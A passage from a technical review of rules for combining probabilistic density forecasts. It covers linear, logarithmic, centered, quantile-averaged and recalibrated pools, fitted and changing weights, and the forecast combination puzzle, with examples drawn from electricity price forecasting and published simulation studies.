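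The probability that a logarithmic pool gives to an event can depend on how the other outcomes are grouped. Suppose that one forecaster gives low prices, normal prices and a price spike probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, while another gives 10%, 80% and 10%. Both give a spike a 10% chance, and their equal-weight mixture also gives 10%. The logarithmic pool with equal weights gives 15% if low and normal prices are separate outcomes, but 10% if they are merged into "no spike" before pooling.

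McConway showed in 1981 that the marginalization property leads to linear pooling. Koliander and colleagues prove a version for densities, in which a rule must be a linear pool if it has this property and returns the common density whenever all the components are identical. They also note that a linear pool treats all components alike only if the weights are equal. The equal-weight mixture is therefore the only rule that meets all three requirements. This gives Smith and Shively's choice a firmer basis than simplicity, provided that treating all components alike is reasonable. Koliander and colleagues add that it may not be if some components are known to be more reliable.

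*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) argues that the marginalization property is a weakness because it can waste information about who is reliable. In its example, Mr. X wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and he asks two professors for the joint probabilities of where Nixon lives and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor gives an absurd answer to the second question, that is a good reason to ignore that professor on the first. The article concludes that the weights in the example should be 1 and 0. A rule that uses only the probabilities for New Jersey and California cannot make this adjustment. Similarly, a supply model with implausible forecasts for South Australia might deserve less weight for Victoria too, but fixed weights do not allow for this.

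No sensible rule has all of these properties. Koliander and colleagues show that if a rule has the marginalization property and is either externally Bayesian or always preserves shared independence, it must copy one component and ignore the others. Genest had reached a similar conclusion from two appealing axioms. Copying one component satisfies ten of the twelve properties Koliander and colleagues examine, more than any other rule they compare, but they would not normally expect it to be a good choice. The number of properties a rule satisfies is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a more basic objection from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek, that a combined distribution is not any one person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one.

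## Other rules for combining the same densities

An equal-weight mixture of calibrated densities is too wide because disagreement between its components adds to its variance. Some alternative rules narrow the mixture using parameters fitted to past outcomes, and others remove the added variance. A forecaster can also keep the mixture and change the weights.

### Adjusting the spread

The spread-adjusted pool comes from weather forecasting, where several teams found that linear pools of roughly calibrated densities were too wide. In the general version by Gneiting and Ranjan, the forecaster shrinks or stretches each component around its own median and then averages as usual:

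$$G_c(y)=\sum_kw_kF_k^0\!\left(\frac{y-m_k}{c}\right).$$

Here $m_k$ is the median of component $k$, and $F_k^0$ is its cumulative distribution function shifted to have median zero. The forecaster chooses the factor $c$ that gives the best average log score on past data. A value of 1 gives the ordinary pool, and a value below 1 narrows the components. In one set of weather forecasts, the fitted values of $c$ ranged from 0.65 to 1.03.

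For symmetric components, the variance is $c^2\sum_kw_k\sigma_k^2+D$, so the factor $c$ scales the component variances but not the disagreement $D$. In the earlier example of five components whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mixture's variance is 1.4 on average, while the correct variance is 0.6. The expected disagreement is 0.4, so a factor of 0.45 corrects this, since $0.45^2+0.4\approx0.6$. If the correlation is below 0.375, however, no factor can correct the variance, because the expected disagreement alone is larger than the correct variance.

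The beta-transformed pool instead changes the cumulative probabilities of the finished pool:

$$G_{\alpha,\beta}(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\big(F_{\text{pool}}(y)\big),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution of a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ nothing changes. With $\alpha=\beta=2$, a cumulative probability $u$ becomes $3u^2-2u^3$, so 10% becomes 2.8%, 50% stays the same and 90% becomes 97.2%. The tails become thinner and the forecast narrower. Values below 1 widen it, and unequal values can correct a forecast that runs too high or too low.

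Gneiting and Ranjan prove that if the components are continuous and cover the same range as the outcomes, some choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ gives the correct PIT variance of 1/12, even with equal weights. The spread-adjusted pool can fail to reach this variance when all the components err in the same direction. However, the beta transformation requires estimating two parameters, and the combined probability of an event is no longer the average of the components' probabilities.

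### Leaving out the disagreement

Knüppel and Krüger propose a simpler correction, the centered pool. The forecaster moves every component to the pool's mean before averaging:

$$f_{\text{cen}}(y)=\sum_kw_kf_k(y-\bar\mu+\mu_k).$$

The centered pool has the same mean as the linear pool, and its variance is the average of the components' variances. It needs no fitted parameters beyond the weights. If the components' variances are right on average, the centered pool's variance is too large by $\mathrm E[D]$, which is half the linear pool's excess. In the five-component example, its variance is 1.0 when it should be 0.6.

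In quantile averaging, the forecaster averages the values at each probability level:

$$Q(p)=\sum_kw_kQ_k(p).$$

Busetti, in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, traces the idea of averaging quantiles to S. B. Vincent in 1912. The $p$-quantile of the $k$th normal density is $\mu_k+\sigma_kz_p$, where $z_p$ is the standard normal quantile. Averaging these quantiles gives $\bar\mu+\bar\sigma z_p$, the $p$-quantile of a normal density with the average mean and the average standard deviation. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives the same argument for any family whose members differ only in location and scale. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that the quantile average has the same mean as the linear pool and always has a lower variance.

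The quantile average's lower variance is a disadvantage when the components are already too narrow, as the densities of human experts often are. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* compares rules on data from 49 studies of expert judgment. A test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the stated probabilities in 28 studies for quantile averages, but in only two for equal-weight mixtures. Krüger shows that when the components are calibrated, the quantile average is too wide by the CRPS measure, though no wider than the linear pool, and is not auto-calibrated. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise that averages the cumulative distribution functions at an angle, between the vertical averaging of probabilities and the horizontal averaging of quantiles.

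The logarithmic pool is the rescaled geometric average described earlier:

$$f_{\log}(y)=\frac{\prod_kf_k(y)^{w_k}}{\int\prod_kf_k(x)^{w_k}\,dx}.$$

The logarithmic pool of normal components is also normal. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the average of the components' precisions, and sharper components have more influence on its mean. Besides being externally Bayesian, the pool is attractive mainly because a low probability from one component strongly lowers the combined probability. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which two experts put the probability of an event at 0.1% and 50%. The logarithmic pool gives about 3%, compared with 25% for the linear pool. This helps if the first expert has good grounds for nearly ruling the event out, but it is dangerous if that expert's model has tails that are too thin, a common fault in forecasts of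 price spikes.

Models A and B from the earlier example, with means of 50 and 80 dollars and standard deviations of 10 and 20, show how much these rules differ:

| Rule (equal weights) | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a price above 70 | Chance of a price above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 65 | 21.8 | 35.7% | 7.9% |
| Centered pool | 65 | 15.8 | 35.5% | 2.0% |
| Quantile averaging | 65 | 15.0 | 36.9% | 1.0% |
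| Logarithmic pool | 56 | 12.6 | 13.4% | 0.03% |

The first three rules give nearly the same probability of a price above 70, but their probabilities of a price above 100 differ by a factor of eight. The choice of rule would therefore matter to a retailer insuring against spikes.

Smith and Shively's densities are joint over five prices, which also limits the choice of rule. Quantile averaging works on one price at a time and leaves the dependence between regions unspecified. A forecaster could center the joint densities by shifting all five means of each component, but this would remove information about how the models' means differ. In the example of the Victorian turbine failure, the centered forecast for New South Wales would rise as much as the mixture's mean does, but it would not show that one model expected a far larger rise.

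### What happens to N(0,1) and N(6,1)

The centered pool moves both densities to 3 and averages two identical curves, which gives $N(3,1)$. Quantile averaging gives the same result, because the average mean is 3 and both standard deviations are 1. For the equal-weight logarithmic pool, the logarithm of the geometric average is, apart from a constant that both components share,

$$-\tfrac14y^2-\tfrac14(y-6)^2=-\tfrac12(y-3)^2-4.5 ,$$

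which is again $N(3,1)$ after rescaling.

Three rules with different justifications return the same narrow density, centered on a value that is very unlikely under both models. The density's central 80% interval runs from 1.7 to 4.3, but if either model is right, the outcome will fall in that interval only 4.3% of the time.

| Rule | Result | Variance | Probability of a value between 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
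| Equal-weight mixture | peaks at 0 and 6 | 10 | 2.3% |
| Spread-adjusted pool, $c=0.5$ | narrower peaks at 0 and 6 | 9.25 | 0.003% |
| Beta-transformed pool, $\alpha=\beta=2$ | peaks near 0.3 and 5.7 | 7.3 | 3.4% |
| Centered pool, quantile averaging, logarithmic pool | one peak at 3 | 1 | 68.3% |

The mixture's variance of 10 and its full density are at least signs that the models disagree, but $N(3,1)$ gives no sign of it. Two models that both forecast $N(3,1)$ would produce the same combined density, and so would models with means of −100 and 106, because none of the three rules widens the forecast when normal components of equal variance move apart.

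When the components are normal, quantile averaging and the logarithmic pool always produce a density with a single peak, however much the components disagree. Wang and colleagues note this for quantile averaging. *LLM-Prior* (2025) cites a theorem of Carvalho and colleagues for the logarithmic pool: if the logarithm of every component density is concave, as it is for a normal density, so is the logarithm of the combined density.

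The logarithmic pool produces a measure of disagreement, the area under the geometric average before rescaling. Here that area is $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1.1%, whereas identical components would give 100%. Rescaling discards this number, but a forecaster could easily publish it.

### When removing the disagreement is acceptable

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* explains that quantile averaging cancels variation between models as if it were sampling error. That assumption is reasonable if the models estimate the same thing from limited data and their means scatter around the right answer. The average is then closer to the truth than most of the models are, and there is no reason to expect outcomes near the individual means.

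A forecaster can check whether sampling error plausibly explains a gap between two models' means. If the models' errors are independent and each has the reported variance of 1, the difference between the means has a standard deviation of 1.4, so a gap of 1 or 2 is ordinary. A gap of 6 is more than four standard deviations, so at least one model must have the wrong variance or a more basic fault, and the forecaster should find out which before combining them.

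The table gives expected scores for the two combined forecasts in two cases. The scores show how confident one would have to be that the truth lies in the middle.

| Outcomes follow | Log score: mixture | Log score: $N(3,1)$ | CRPS: mixture | CRPS: $N(3,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two components | −2.11 | −5.92 | 1.78 | 2.45 |
| $N(3,1)$ | −4.11 | −1.42 | 1.24 | 0.56 |

Under the log score, $N(3,1)$ is the better choice only if the middle case has a probability above 59%. Under the CRPS, the threshold is 50%, because the loss from choosing wrongly is 0.67 either way.

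Removing disagreement works badly when the models represent rival situations, such as a transmission line that is either full or not, because the outcome will be near one of the forecasts and not between them. The choice is harder to judge when the models condition on different information. On the hot evening in the earlier example, such models agreed and their forecasts were all far too low, so neither keeping nor removing disagreement would have helped.

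For routine forecasts with small disagreements, removal can improve calibration at little risk. It is dangerous when a rare large disagreement occurs, and a forecaster can guard against this by publishing $D$ or the separate components with the narrower density.

### Weights fitted to past scores

Hall and Mitchell in 2007, and Geweke and Amisano in 2011, kept the linear pool but chose the weights that would have given the best average log score in the past:

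$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sum_kw_kf_{k,t}(y_t).$$

Suppose two models issued $N(0,1)$ and $N(6,1)$ on each of 100 occasions, and 80 outcomes were near 0 and 20 near 6. The densities barely overlap, so the best weights are almost exactly 0.8 and 0.2, which give the pool a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 6.76. The Bayesian updating described earlier, also called Bayesian model averaging, would give practically all the weight to $N(0,1)$, which has almost no density near the other 20 outcomes. Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, describe this collapse onto one model as a major drawback when the aim is to combine forecasts.

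Fitted weights cannot help if the outcomes cluster around 3, because the best weights are then equal and the pool still has its peaks in the wrong places. The fitted pool also still contains disagreement. Knüppel and Krüger point out that the weights giving the best mean tend to produce a lot of it, and hence a poor variance. The best weights for the whole density therefore lean towards a single component more than the best weights for the mean do.

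The main drawback of fitting the weights is estimation error. In the example, the fitted weight is the share of outcomes near 0, with a standard error of 0.13 after 10 outcomes and 0.04 after 100. When the densities overlap more, each outcome is less informative about the weights. If the correct weights are 0.55 and 0.45, using them instead of equal weights raises the expected log score by only 0.005. Estimating one weight from $T$ independent outcomes lowers the expected log score by about $1/(2T)$, so fitting improves on equal weights only after about 100 outcomes. Estimation error is one reason why equal weights are hard to beat, which forecasters call the forecast combination puzzle.

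Wadsworth and Niemi's method lets the forecaster choose how far to move from equal weights. It gives each set of weights $w$ a probability proportional to

$$\exp\{-\eta\,T\,S_T(w)\}\,\pi(w),$$

where $S_T(w)$ is the pool's average past score, with lower values better, and $\pi$ is a prior distribution that can favour equal weights. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the influence of the data. For changing conditions, they multiply the influence of each past score by 0.98 for every period that has gone by, which gives the method an effective memory of about 50 periods.

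### Weights that change with conditions

A forecaster who knew in advance when each model was reliable could change the weights with every forecast. In the two-normal example, given a signal that the line is full, the forecaster might put all the weight on $N(6,1)$. This would remove the extra spread by using information that equal weights ignore.

Krüger proves that weights based on more information can never have a worse expected score, provided they use the information optimally. In practice the forecaster has to estimate how well each model will score under the current conditions. Krüger predicts the scores from the distance between each pair of densities and the implied score of each density, all of which are available before the outcome. With five models, this means 10 distances and five implied scores. To avoid overfitting, Krüger runs a separate regression on each of the 15 and averages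 the predictions.

Such weights need a record of scores from every kind of condition in which they will be used. The Victorian turbine failure happened at a level of supply that Victoria exceeded in only about 2% of half-hours, or roughly 350 of Smith and Shively's 17,808 observations. Neighbouring half-hours tend to have similar errors, so the number of independent cases is much smaller.

Other methods track changes over time without modelling their causes. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use a pool that weights models by their discounted past log scores. They compute this pool with 12 discount factors, from 1, which weights all past scores equally, to 0.001, which relies almost entirely on the latest score. They then combine the 12 pools, weighting each by its recent performance.

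### Weights that change with the outcome

One model may be good at predicting ordinary prices and another at predicting spikes. A single weight per model cannot account for this, so some rules let the weight depend on the value $y$ at which the forecaster evaluates the density. Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2022), in *Quantile density combination*, weight each model differently at different quantiles of the forecast, based on how well it predicted those quantiles in the past.

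Bayesian predictive synthesis is a more general framework. The forecaster treats the components $h_1,\dots,h_K$ as data and combines them through a synthesis function $\alpha$:

$$p(y\mid h_1,\dots,h_K)=\int\alpha(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_K)\prod_kh_k(x_k)\,dx .$$

To simulate from the combined density, the forecaster draws one value $x_k$ from each component and then draws $y$ from the synthesis function $\alpha$ given those values. If $\alpha$ picks one of the $x_k$ at random with fixed probabilities, the result is the linear pool. If $\alpha$ is a regression that averages the values and adds noise with variance $v$, then $N(0,1)$ and $N(6,1)$ become $N(3,\,0.5+v)$. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines whether the combined density keeps the disagreement between the components. McAlinn and West's influential 2019 version uses a regression whose coefficients change over time, which lets the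 forecaster estimate the models' biases and the dependence between them.

Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, develop a version that picks one component's value, with probabilities that depend on the values drawn. An earlier method gave each component a bell-shaped weight with a maximum height, and the heights had to sum to one, so no component could ever take over completely from another. Matano and Irie show that with a very wide fallback density, the fitted bells can become so broad that the weights are almost constant. They replace them with

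$$w_k(x)=\frac{e^{\eta_k(x_k)}}{1+\sum_le^{\eta_l(x_l)}},\qquad \eta_k(x_k)=\gamma_{k0}+\gamma_{k1}x_k+\gamma_{k2}x_k^2 .$$

The remaining probability goes to the fallback density, which covers outcomes that are unlikely under every component. The method also estimates a bias and extra noise for each component.

Flexible weights matter most where the components overlap. For $N(0,1)$ and $N(6,1)$, the drawn values are almost always near 0 and near 6, so the weights can reshape the two peaks but cannot move them to 3. Only the bias terms could move them there, if past outcomes had clustered near 3.

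With five components and no squared terms, the method has 20 parameters, compared with four free weights in a linear pool. In one of Matano and Irie's two simulated settings, a fitted linear pool had the best log score with 10 training outcomes, but the new weights did better with 100 and 1,000. The forecaster also needs a record of price spikes to learn which model to trust during them, and Smith and Shively's data for New South Wales had only 46 half-hours with prices above 500 dollars.

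### Recalibration that changes over time

Wu and Griffin's own contribution leaves the weights alone and corrects the finished pool. Like the beta-transformed pool, it passes the cumulative probabilities through an increasing curve $\tau$, but the curve changes after every outcome:

$$\tilde F_t(y)=\tau_{\theta_t}\big(F_t(y)\big).$$

The method uses either the beta curve or a spline, which joins several short curves and can correct a PIT histogram with more than one hump. Once the outcome is known, the method calculates the pool's PIT and moves the parameters $\theta_t$ in the direction that would have most improved the latest log score. Five versions run side by side, ranging from one that never changes the forecast to one that adapts rapidly, and the method gives more weight to those that have recently done well.

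This procedure can react only after errors have appeared. Wu and Griffin therefore add a second curve, which a small neural network sets from eight features of the current forecast, such as its width, skewness and tail lengths. The network compares each feature with its own past values, so it treats every feature as typical for the first 20 forecasts, while the history is still short.

If two models always issued $N(0,1)$ and $N(6,1)$, the ideal recalibration curve would turn the mixture into whatever distribution the outcomes followed. If the outcomes were near 3, the PIT histogram would have a spike in the middle, and recalibration would move probability there. If they were near 0 half of the time and near 6 otherwise, the histogram would be flat and the mixture would stay as it was. Unlike the centered pool, recalibration removes the gap between the models only when past outcomes support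 it.

In practice, the amount of disagreement varies, and a curve fitted on days when the models nearly agreed may be wrong when they disagree. The network receives only the shape of the pool, so it can respond to an unusually wide forecast but can't distinguish a pool that is wide because the models disagree from one that is wide because all five are equally uncertain. Wu and Griffin also show that the expected gain in log score can't exceed a measure of how far the PIT distribution is from uniform. When a pool is already close to calibrated, there is little to gain, and a badly estimated curve will make the forecast worse.

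## Simulation experiments, where the true distribution is known

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the process that generates the outcomes and so can compare a combined density with the true one. When the components are calibrated, the mixtures are too wide, as theory predicts, but they can still be more accurate than the best component. Simulations also help explain why equal weights often match or beat fitted ones. With a short record, errors in the fitted weights can reduce accuracy by more than better weights would improve it.

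### Three forecasters who share one signal

Gneiting and Ranjan generate outcomes from

$$Y=X_0+X_1+X_2+1.1X_3+\varepsilon ,$$

where the four signals and the noise are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. All three forecasters see $X_0$, and each also sees one private signal: $X_1$, $X_2$ or $X_3$. They issue the correct distribution given what they see, so all three are calibrated. The third is slightly sharper because its private signal matters more.

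Gneiting and Ranjan fitted each combination rule to 500 cases by maximising the average log score, and tested it on 500 new ones.

| Forecast | PIT variance (calibrated: 0.083) | Typical stated standard deviation | Log score on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 0.081 | 1.79 | −2.018 |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.086 | 1.79 | −2.022 |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.085 | 1.73 | −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
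| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | −1.892 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The linear pool is clearly overdispersed, but it beats the best forecaster by 0.07. The two corrected pools are close to calibrated and gain another 0.03 to 0.04. The spread-adjusted pool does this by narrowing each component to 78% of its original width.

The linear pool in this experiment is not an equal-weight mixture. Its fitted weights are 0.21, 0.25 and 0.53, each with a standard error of about 0.08. But the equal-weight case is easy to work out from the same design. The components' variances are 3.21, 3.21 and 3.00, which average 3.14. The expected disagreement comes only from the private signals:

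$$\mathrm E[D]=\tfrac13(1+1+1.21)-\tfrac19(1+1+1.21)=0.71 .$$

The mixture's variance therefore averages $3.14+0.71=3.85$, while its mean has an error variance of only $3.14-0.71=2.43$. With the fitted weights, the same formulas give 3.76 and 2.44. Fitting the weights made the density slightly narrower and the mean very slightly worse. Treating both mixtures as normal gives a rough estimate of 0.003 for the expected gain in log score from fitting.

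The information that the forecasters held separately could have produced a much more accurate forecast. The table shows the error variance at each stage and the expected log score of a normal density with that variance.

| Basis of the forecast | Error variance | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 3 alone | 3.00 | −1.97 |
| Equal-weight average of the three means | 2.43 | −1.86 |
| Best use of the three means | 2.05 | −1.78 |
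| All four signals | 1.00 | −1.42 |

The third row puts weights of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.57 on the three means. These add up to 1.52 because each private signal appears in only one of the means, and an ordinary average shrinks it too much. A linear pool can't use these weights because its weights must sum to one. Someone who saw every signal would do far better still. The equal-weight mixture has an expected log score of about −1.91 on the same rough calculation. Correcting its width would raise that score by about 0.05, while sharing the signals would raise it by about 0.5.

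### Two forecasters with no shared signal

Knüppel and Krüger simulate a simpler case to separate the effect on the mean from the effect on the variance. The outcome is $X_1+X_2+U$, where the three terms have variances of 1, 1.5 and 1. One forecaster sees $X_1$ and correctly states a variance of 2.5, and the other sees $X_2$ and correctly states 2. The simulation has 1,000 runs of 10,000 observations each. No parameters are estimated, so the results show the effect of the combination rule alone.

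The simulations compare the linear pool with the centered pool, which removes the disagreement, and with a third pool that also shrinks the components until the variance is right on average. The third pool requires the expected disagreement, which is known in a simulation but usually not in practice. The simulations use the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is the log score of a normal density with the forecast's mean and variance. The values below follow from the design for equal weights, with the sign set so that higher is better.

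| Forecast | Stated variance (average) | Actual error variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better forecaster alone | 2.00 | 2.00 | −1.77 |
| Linear pool | 2.88 | 1.63 | −1.73 |
| Centered pool | 2.25 | 1.63 | −1.69 |
| Pool with the correct variance | 1.63 | 1.63 | −1.66 |

The equal-weight mixture beats the better forecaster even though its variance is 77% too high, and removing the disagreement roughly doubles the gain.

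Knüppel and Krüger also varied the weights. The combined mean was most accurate with a weight of 0.40 on the first forecaster, but the linear pool scored best at 0.24, or at 0.30 under the ordinary log score. The lower weights scored better because they reduced the disagreement. For the centered pool, which has less excess variance to remove, the best weight was 0.37. Weights fitted to a linear pool by log score therefore partly correct its width, so they are not a measure of how informative each component is.

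In a second case, both signals have a variance of 1 and follow a heavy-tailed $t$-distribution with five degrees of freedom. Equal weights are then best for all three pools. The linear pool still scores worse than the centered one over more than half of the possible weights. The pool with the correct variance has a very slightly worse log score than the centered pool, because the component densities have slightly the wrong shape and the centered pool's extra width happens to offset part of that error.

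### The forecast combination puzzle

Forecasters were surprised that simple averages kept outperforming combinations with supposedly better weights. According to Wang and colleagues, Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that they found combinations did well compared with single models, but that the best weighting schemes were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data. The early evidence concerned single-number forecasts and squared error.

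Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the result to error in estimating the weights from a limited sample, and support this with a small simulation and a second look at one of Stock and Watson's studies. The argument is short for two unbiased forecasts with errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. If the first has a fixed weight $w$, the error variance of the combination is a quadratic in $w$, which one can write as

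$$V(w)=V^*+(w-w^*)^2\,\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2),$$

where $w^*$ is the best weight and $V^*$ the lowest possible variance. Equal weights cost $(\tfrac12-w^*)^2\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)$. Now suppose the forecaster estimates the weight as $\hat w$, correctly on average and independently of the next errors. The expected cost is $\operatorname{var}(\hat w)\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)$. The last factor is the same in both expressions, so fitting beats equal weights only if

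$$\operatorname{var}(\hat w)<\left(\tfrac12-w^*\right)^2 .$$

In words, the standard error of the fitted weight has to be smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half.

Treating the fit as a regression shows how much estimating the weight increases the combined forecast's error variance. The weight estimated from $T$ past errors has a variance of about $V^*/\big(T\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)\big)$, where $V^*$ is the lowest possible error variance. The expected increase is therefore about $V^*/T$, or 3.3% of $V^*$ after 30 outcomes. With $K$ forecasts there are $K-1$ free weights, so the expected increase is about $(K-1)V^*/T$.

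Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, drop the assumption that the weights are independent of the forecasts. The two may be correlated because they are often estimated from the same data. In that case the combination can be biased even if every forecast is unbiased, and its variance contains additional terms. The best average value for an estimated weight may also differ from $w^*$. A combination with "optimal" weights can therefore do worse than one of its components alone.

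### A million short samples

Claeskens and colleagues measure these effects in a simulation that closely follows one by Smith and Wallis. Each value in the series depends on the previous two through coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. One forecast uses only the latest value, and the other uses only the value before it. The forecaster estimates the weight from 30 observations and knows everything else. The study repeats the experiment a million times for each pair of coefficients.

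The experiments compare equal weights with two sets of fitted weights. The full formula uses the error variances of both forecasts and the covariance between their errors. The simpler version ignores the covariance and makes each forecast's weight proportional to one divided by its error variance. The table gives the error variance of the combined forecast and the best weight implied by the coefficients.

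| $\phi_1,\ \phi_2$ | Best weight on the first forecast | Equal weights | Fitted, full formula | Fitted, ignoring covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.032 | 1.067 | 1.034 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.222 | 1.269 | 1.224 |
| 0.5, −0.7 | 0.28 | 1.464 | 1.464 | 1.441 |
| 0.5, −0.9 | 0.16 | 2.706 | 2.284 | 2.320 |
| 0.5, 0.1 | 0.88 | 1.052 | 1.041 | 1.041 |

When equal weights are best, the full formula loses 3% to 4%, close to the 3.3% from the regression argument. The third row is the break-even point, where the best weight is about 0.22 away from one half and the standard error of the fitted weight, calculated from the regression formula, is also about 0.22. In the fourth row the two forecasts differ greatly in quality, and fitting reduces the error variance by 16%.

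In the last row, both fitted versions beat equal weights, but the first forecast alone beats all three, with an error variance of 1.010. The ideal combination would lower this only to 1.006, so there was almost nothing to gain from combining. Comparing only fitted and equal weights would not have revealed this, which is a reason to include the best individual forecast in such tests.

The simpler weights lose at most about 1% when equal weights are best, and they capture most of the gain when the forecasts differ. This agrees with Smith and Wallis, who recommend ignoring the covariances when estimating weights. The covariance is hard to estimate from a short record, and the full formula is very sensitive to it when the errors are highly correlated.

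The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many outcomes five models would need before estimated weights beat equal ones. Suppose, for illustration, that all five share an error with variance 0.5. Four of them also have an independent error with variance 0.5, and the fifth has one with variance 1.5, so its total error variance is twice that of the others. Equal weights give an error variance of 0.640 and the best weights give 0.615, a difference of 4%. Estimating four free weights increases the error variance by a fraction of about $4/T$, so the full fit beats equal weights only after roughly 100 independent outcomes. Weights that ignore the covariance would reach 0.617 if the error variances were known. The possible gain is small because no choice of weights can reduce the shared error. Price spikes that none of the regional electricity models predicts would have the same effect.

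### Other explanations

Estimation error may not be the only cause. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions structural breaks as another accepted explanation, but argues that the two together still do not fully explain the puzzle. If a break changes the best weight from 0.8 to 0.2, a forecaster who keeps using 0.8 then has an excess error variance of $0.36\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)$. With equal weights, it is $0.09\operatorname{var}(e_1-e_2)$ both before and after the break.

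Some of the puzzle may also come from how researchers compare methods. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that two combinations of the same models are hard to tell apart, because uncertainty in the models themselves can obscure even large differences in the weights. The weights have to be "surprisingly disparate" before the difference in accuracy becomes meaningful. If a test finds no significant difference between fitted and equal weights, the test may just be weak. In Smith and Wallis's example from Stock and Watson, the advantage of the simple average was also too small to matter in practice.

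*A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) shows how the trade-off depends on the restrictions placed on the weights. Under squared error, unrestricted weights always fit the past at least as well as weights that must sum to one, and these fit at least as well as weights that must also be non-negative. For new data, the expected squared error is the sum of unavoidable noise, squared bias and the variance of the combined forecast. Tighter restrictions tend to increase the bias. Equal weights are the extreme case, with nothing left to estimate. In the three-forecaster experiment, forcing the weights on the means to sum to one raises the lowest possible error variance from 2.05 to 2.42. With 500 cases for fitting, removing that restriction would add little estimation error by comparison.

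### Densities and larger samples

In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove a result for full densities and proper scoring rules. Estimating the weights adds no variability to the pool's expected score "at first order", meaning in the terms that shrink most slowly as the sample size $n$ grows. The expected score is flat at its maximum, so an estimation error in the weights proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ changes the score by an amount proportional to only $1/n$.

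Forecasters normally fit each component model on its own and choose the weights afterwards. The parameter values that make a model best on its own usually don't make the pool best, so the pool's score still slopes at those values, and an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in the parameters changes the score by the same order. Zischke and colleagues conclude that most of the variation in a pool's performance comes from the fitted models rather than the weights. Estimating the models and weights together gives a better expected score in large samples and less variation.

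Their simulation uses a series whose mean and variance both change over time. One component models only the changing mean, and the other models only the changing variance, so no linear pool of the two can match the true distribution. They fit the pools on every sample size from 500 to 2,000, repeat this 1,000 times, and score each fitted pool on 100 times as many observations as they used to fit it. They report that the simulations agree with the theory.

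The results of Zischke and colleagues and of Claeskens and colleagues are compatible, although Zischke and colleagues present theirs as a contradiction. Fitting the weights adds an error proportional to $1/n$, which is about 3% of the error variance with 30 outcomes and 0.2% with 500, so it matters mainly in short records. With enough stable data, fitted weights should beat equal weights unless equal weights happen to be best, in which case the two will perform almost identically.

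### A bad component

Fitted weights can also outperform equal weights with very little data if one component is clearly poor. Matano and Irie compare seven methods in two settings, fitting them to 10, 100 or 1,000 outcomes and testing them on 10,000. In the first setting, half of the outcomes come from the centre of a standard normal distribution and half from the tails of a normal with standard deviation 3. The components are those two normal densities. In the second, both components have the wrong mean and standard deviation. The table gives log scores.

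| Outcomes used for fitting | First setting: equal weights | First setting: fitted pool | Second setting: equal weights | Second setting: fitted pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.651 | −2.500 | −2.224 | −2.209 |
| 100 | −2.644 | −2.486 | −2.206 | −2.097 |
| 1,000 | −2.645 | −2.499 | −2.191 | −2.069 |

The fitted pool wins all six comparisons and also has the lower CRPS each time. But the equal-weight pool gives a third of its weight to a fallback density with a standard deviation of 10, which is far too wide for these outcomes. A rough calculation for the first setting suggests that equal weights on the two real components would score about −2.57, which closes half of the gap to the fitted pool. The wider component alone would score about −2.50, as well as the fitted pool. The experiment therefore supports removing poor components more than fine-tuning the weights of good ones. Each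 entry also comes from a single simulated data set, so the narrow result with 10 outcomes in the second setting could easily reverse in another.

The puzzle persists despite more computing power. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trains a neural network to estimate a combination of two standard types of time-series model directly, instead of fitting the models first and then the weights. On a public archive of real series, the network's forecasts beat the equal-weight average in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data set.

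### How far the designs resemble the electricity market

The case for fitting weights is strongest when the record is long and stable, there are few components, and some are much better than others. The five regional models may differ enough in quality, but their test record covers a single summer and contains much less information than 100 independent outcomes would. If the five models were as different as in the invented example, a full fit would probably have done worse than equal weights.

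That estimate depends on the errors having stable variances and correlations. Most of the simulated outcomes are normal or only moderately heavy-tailed, and Zischke and colleagues cap their series at −5 and 5 because rare extreme values would distort the results. In the electricity market, a few such values could determine the fitted weights, and the formula for the weights' standard error would then be unreliable.

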